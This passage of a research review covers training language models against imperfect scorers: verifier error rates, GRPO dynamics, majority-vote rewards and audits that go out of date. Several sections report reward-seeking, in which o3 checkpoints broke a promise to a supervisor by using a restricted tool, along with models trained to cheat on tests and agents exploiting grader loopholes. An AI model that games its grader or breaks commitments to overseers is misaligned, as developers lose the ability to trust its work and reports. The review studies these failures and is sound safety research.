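In the running example, the generator is right 10% of the time, and wrong answers that pass the scorer make up another 4.5% of its output. Suppose training removes every answer the scorer would reject and leaves the rest in the same proportions. The generator is now right 67% of the time, and the other 33% of its output is wrong but passes. The scorer's false positive rate has risen from 5% to 100% although the scorer is unchanged, so drawing more candidates and filtering them again would not help.

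### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Developers often add a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for departing from the original model. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and the penalty has weight β. The model that best balances reward and penalty makes accepted answers e^(1/β) times as likely, relative to rejected ones, as they were before training. In the running example, this gives:

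| Penalty weight β | Output that the scorer accepts | Output that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 67% |

The table illustrates Dorner and colleagues' result that, as β approaches zero, the best trained model matches rejection sampling, including its precision ceiling. They suggest this explains a previous finding that training a model to imitate its own accepted answers works about as well as reinforcement learning on the same reward. They say only that the ceiling "might" carry over to trained models, because the proof describes the best solution to the training problem, which a real training run may not reach.

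The result also requires some penalty, however small. Without one, any model whose answers always pass earns the full reward, even if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes a group of attempts at each problem and training favors those that score above the group's average. A right attempt earns an average reward of t, the true positive rate, and a wrong one earns f, the false positive rate. The direction of training therefore depends on t − f. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the success rate p changes at the rate

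η × (t − f) × [p(1 − p)]² / √(s(1 − s))

where η sets the size of the training steps and s is the share of attempts that the scorer accepts. If t is greater than f, accuracy rises toward 100%. If they are equal, it has no tendency to rise or fall, and if t is smaller, it falls toward zero. Scoring errors change how long training takes but, as long as t stays above f, not where it ends. Training is slow when p is near 0 or 1, and it cannot start if p is exactly zero, because the model never produces a right answer to reinforce.

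According to this formula, the generator in the running example would eventually reach 100%, not 67%. The results differ because Dorner and colleagues assume that the scorer always gives the same answer the same verdict, while Rad and colleagues assume that its errors are random on each attempt. Under the second assumption, the scorer will usually reject a wrong answer that it accepted once.

The two kinds of error have different effects when training repeatedly keeps only the accepted answers. If the scorer makes new random errors each round, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, which is 18, so accuracy rises from 10% to 67%, then 97%, then 99.8%. If the scorer always gives the same answer the same verdict, accuracy reaches 67% in the first round and stays there, because every remaining answer already passes.

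Fixed verdicts are the better model of most real scorers. A set of tests passes the same wrong program every time, and language-model judges tend to repeat their mistakes. Rad and colleagues prove that when several kinds of answer earn the reward, GRPO without a penalty converges on the one that was most common at the start. Their equations therefore imply a worse outcome than a ceiling if the scorer always accepts a particular wrong answer and that answer starts out more common than any other accepted one, because training would converge on it.

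### The test of "Rate or Fate?"

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. The model wrote eight attempts per problem, and training did not penalize it for departing from the original model. The researchers treated unit test results as the truth, then changed some verdicts at random to produce chosen values of t and f. They trained five models for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

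| t | f | t − f | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The results match the predicted reversal. The model lost nearly all of its ability to solve these problems when trained with a scorer that accepted wrong programs only slightly more often than right ones. The fall may be exaggerated, though, because the training software gave zero reward to answers that ran past the length limit, even if they were on course to be right.

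Two of the scorers had the same t − f of 0.3, but the one that never accepted a wrong program produced the larger gain. The formula explains this because that scorer's verdicts vary less at the starting success rate, which makes the denominator smaller and the predicted improvement about 2.3 times as fast. The measured gain was 1.8 times as large. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result for the last stage of training, but that result favors the other scorer.

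The experiment stopped after two passes through the problems, when the scores were still far apart, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether training with a faulty scorer eventually catches up with training with a perfect one. They tested only random errors, so the results don't show what happens when a scorer keeps accepting the same wrong program. They also kept the error rates constant, whereas in practice these can change as the model changes.

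### Training on a majority vote

Majority voting is a scorer that repeats its errors, and some researchers use it as a reward when they have no answer key. The model attempts a problem many times, and every attempt that agrees with the most common answer gets the reward. If that answer is wrong, training makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common answer was wrong much more often on harder benchmarks.

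To address this, they have a language model turn each solution's calculations into a short program and run it. A solution whose answer matches the program's output gets extra votes. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model solved.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 32.7 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 | 73.0 |
| Vote with program checks | 20.8 | 74.6 |

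Training on the vote helped a great deal overall, even though it must have reinforced some wrong answers. The untrained model solved fewer of the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than of the medium ones (36.3%), so some of the gain may have come from better formatting or shorter solutions. The program checks added most on AIME, where wrong majorities are more common. They added two percentage points on the hardest MATH-500 problems and almost nothing on the easiest.

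### Search that revises its own candidates

Candidates can adapt to a scorer even when the model's weights stay fixed. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses numerical feedback to refine its proposed solutions. In general, a search of this kind works as follows:

1. The model proposes several candidates.
2. An automatic evaluator runs each one and gives it a score.
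3. The system puts some of the best candidates, with their scores, into the next prompt.
4. The model revises them, and the loop repeats.

A loose evaluator is a bigger problem in a revision loop than in best-of-N. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets an undeserved high score because of a gap in the evaluator. A search that draws 1,000 independent candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such candidate, but they remain rare, so a developer who spots the fault can discard them and still use the rest. In a revision loop, later candidates are built from the high-scoring one and may inherit its flaw or make it worse. The developer then has to tighten the evaluator, rescore the stored candidates and resume the search from those that still pass.

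Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, give an extreme case from simplified engine design. They optimized a neural network against a learned scorer without keeping the network's designs within set bounds. The scorer rated the designs as almost certain to be feasible, with an average of 0.9999, but only 1.8% were feasible. The missing bounds probably made this failure much worse, since a learned scorer is least reliable on designs unlike those it was trained on.

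### Models that follow the grader

Besides repeating answers that happened to pass, a trained model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, even when the user or developer wants something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate the two motives. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards one behavior and the developer prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then does what the grader in its own documents rewards, the model is giving more weight to the grader than to the developer. The researchers taught the preferences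 through training rather than stating them in a prompt, because models often recognize such prompts as tests.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

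| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on programming style more closely on average across 14 coding tests, although the trend varied from test to test. Their response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

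*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a check of the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. One of them, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted 86 percentage points toward the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, shifted far less.

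The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards doesn't always produce the effect.

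Reward-seeking would make a scorer's false positive rate harder to predict, because wrong answers would tend to be the kind the scorer is worst at detecting. Suppose training raises the success rate in the running example from 10% to 50%, but the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 5% to 50%. The precision ceiling then falls slightly, from 67% to 64%, even though the generator is right five times as often.

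### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

A habit can spread in training without being rewarded itself if it tends to accompany answers that are rewarded. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and the scorer accepts 30% of those attempts and 10% of the others. If training keeps only the accepted attempts, the share with such reasoning rises to 43%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the same effect in a small simulation of GRPO. Traits that correlated positively with the quality of an action became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward did not depend on the traits directly.

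*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about these pressures are qualitative, and the measurements are meant to give researchers a common basis for comparing and testing those arguments.

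Variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure. A trick that works in only one of 100 training environments is reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. If the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments reduces the reinforcement for each narrow trick but not for the general habit. *Physics of RL* studies this in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety allows reward-seeking reasoning to dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a power law.

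This remains a hypothesis about real language models. Varied training could also weaken narrow exploits, which would make scorers more reliable on some tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes such exploits in four training games with different built-in loopholes. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to.

### Audits that go out of date

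Training the model can raise the scorer's false positive rate far above the value measured beforehand. In the running example, it rose from 5% to 100%. Auditing the scorer again on the new model's output can address this, but Cieślak and Łubiński show that a repeat audit can also make a good scorer look bad.

The problem arises when success has several requirements and the scorer checks only one of them. On GSM8K, a successful answer had to be correct and appear in a box, but the scorer checked only for the box. Training raised the share of successful answers from 30% to 65% and the share with a box from 42% to 98%. The audit used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the scores separated successful answers from all others. This fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance, although the scorer could still recognize a missing box almost perfectly.

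The audit score fell because the model's mistakes had changed. If q is the share of failed answers that already have a box, a perfect box-checker has an area of

1 − q/2

The box-checker ranks every successful answer above a failed answer without a box, but ties it with a failed answer that has one. A tie counts as half, so the audit score is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failed answers that have a box. That share was 0.16 before training and 0.96 afterward, so the score fell from 0.92 to 0.52. After training, the audit measured almost entirely whether the box-checker could detect wrong arithmetic, which it was never designed to do.

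A developer who responds by retraining the scorer can damage it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with programs for analyzing heart recordings, which had to run within limits on time and memory. Their two scorers, a neural network and a set of decision trees, at first perfectly detected programs that exceeded the limits. They then retrained the scorers on output from improved versions of two generators, Llama and Phi. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for detecting programs over the limits in the original generators' output.

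| Retraining data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New output, labelled by overall success | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| New output, labelled by the limits | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus old output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scorers trained on labels for overall success learned to detect failures other than exceeding the limits. Correct labels for the limits were not always enough either, because the improved generators seldom exceeded them and the new data contained few examples to learn from. Adding output from the original generators solved both problems. When scorers trained on overall success filtered 16 candidates, the share of chosen programs that exceeded the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

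The experiment used small scorers and a requirement that a computer can check exactly, so the damage to a large language-model judge could be greater or smaller. Even so, a developer auditing scorers should test each one on the requirement it is meant to check, using both the new generator's output and older failures. If only 3% of the new generator's failed answers break the requirement, a developer relying on them alone would have to label about 3,300 to find 100 examples.

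### A search that did not find the loophole

Optimizing against a scorer does not always produce visible gaming. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an agent that designs machine-learning models and explains its choices. The scorer tests each explanation by changing the design to contradict it. For example, if the agent says an input is important, the scorer removes that input, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls.

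The score is roughly the average fall in accuracy when a claim is contradicted, so an agent can raise it without improving the design by leaving out claims that don't affect accuracy. Suppose an agent makes eight claims. Contradicting each of the first four lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and contradicting the other four has no effect, so the average is one point. Leaving out the last four would double it.

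In the agent's original settings, the score had almost no influence on the search. Its average contribution to the objective was less than 9% of the typical variation in accuracy between designs, so finding no gaming at those settings would have shown little. Lee and colleagues raised the score's weight until its contribution was about 40 to 60 times that variation on two of the six data sets. The agent still did not make significantly fewer claims. When they explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four data sets.

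The agent was therefore able to use the loophole, but the search did not find it. Lee and colleagues call this null result "largely structural" and do not treat it as evidence that the scorer is robust. The feedback never included the number of claims, and each search had at most 38 rounds to discover that it mattered. The real scorer also tested some claims together, so dropping one did not always raise the score. A longer search, or training on the score, might produce a different result.

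The results were more worrying when the agent could use the scorer before submitting an explanation. The agent could test up to four inputs per round and then choose which claims to make. On a credit-scoring data set, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the explanation score on data the search had not used fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Special scoring rules for designs with few inputs may explain part of the fall. A developer who tracked only the share of claims that passed would still have seen an improvement.
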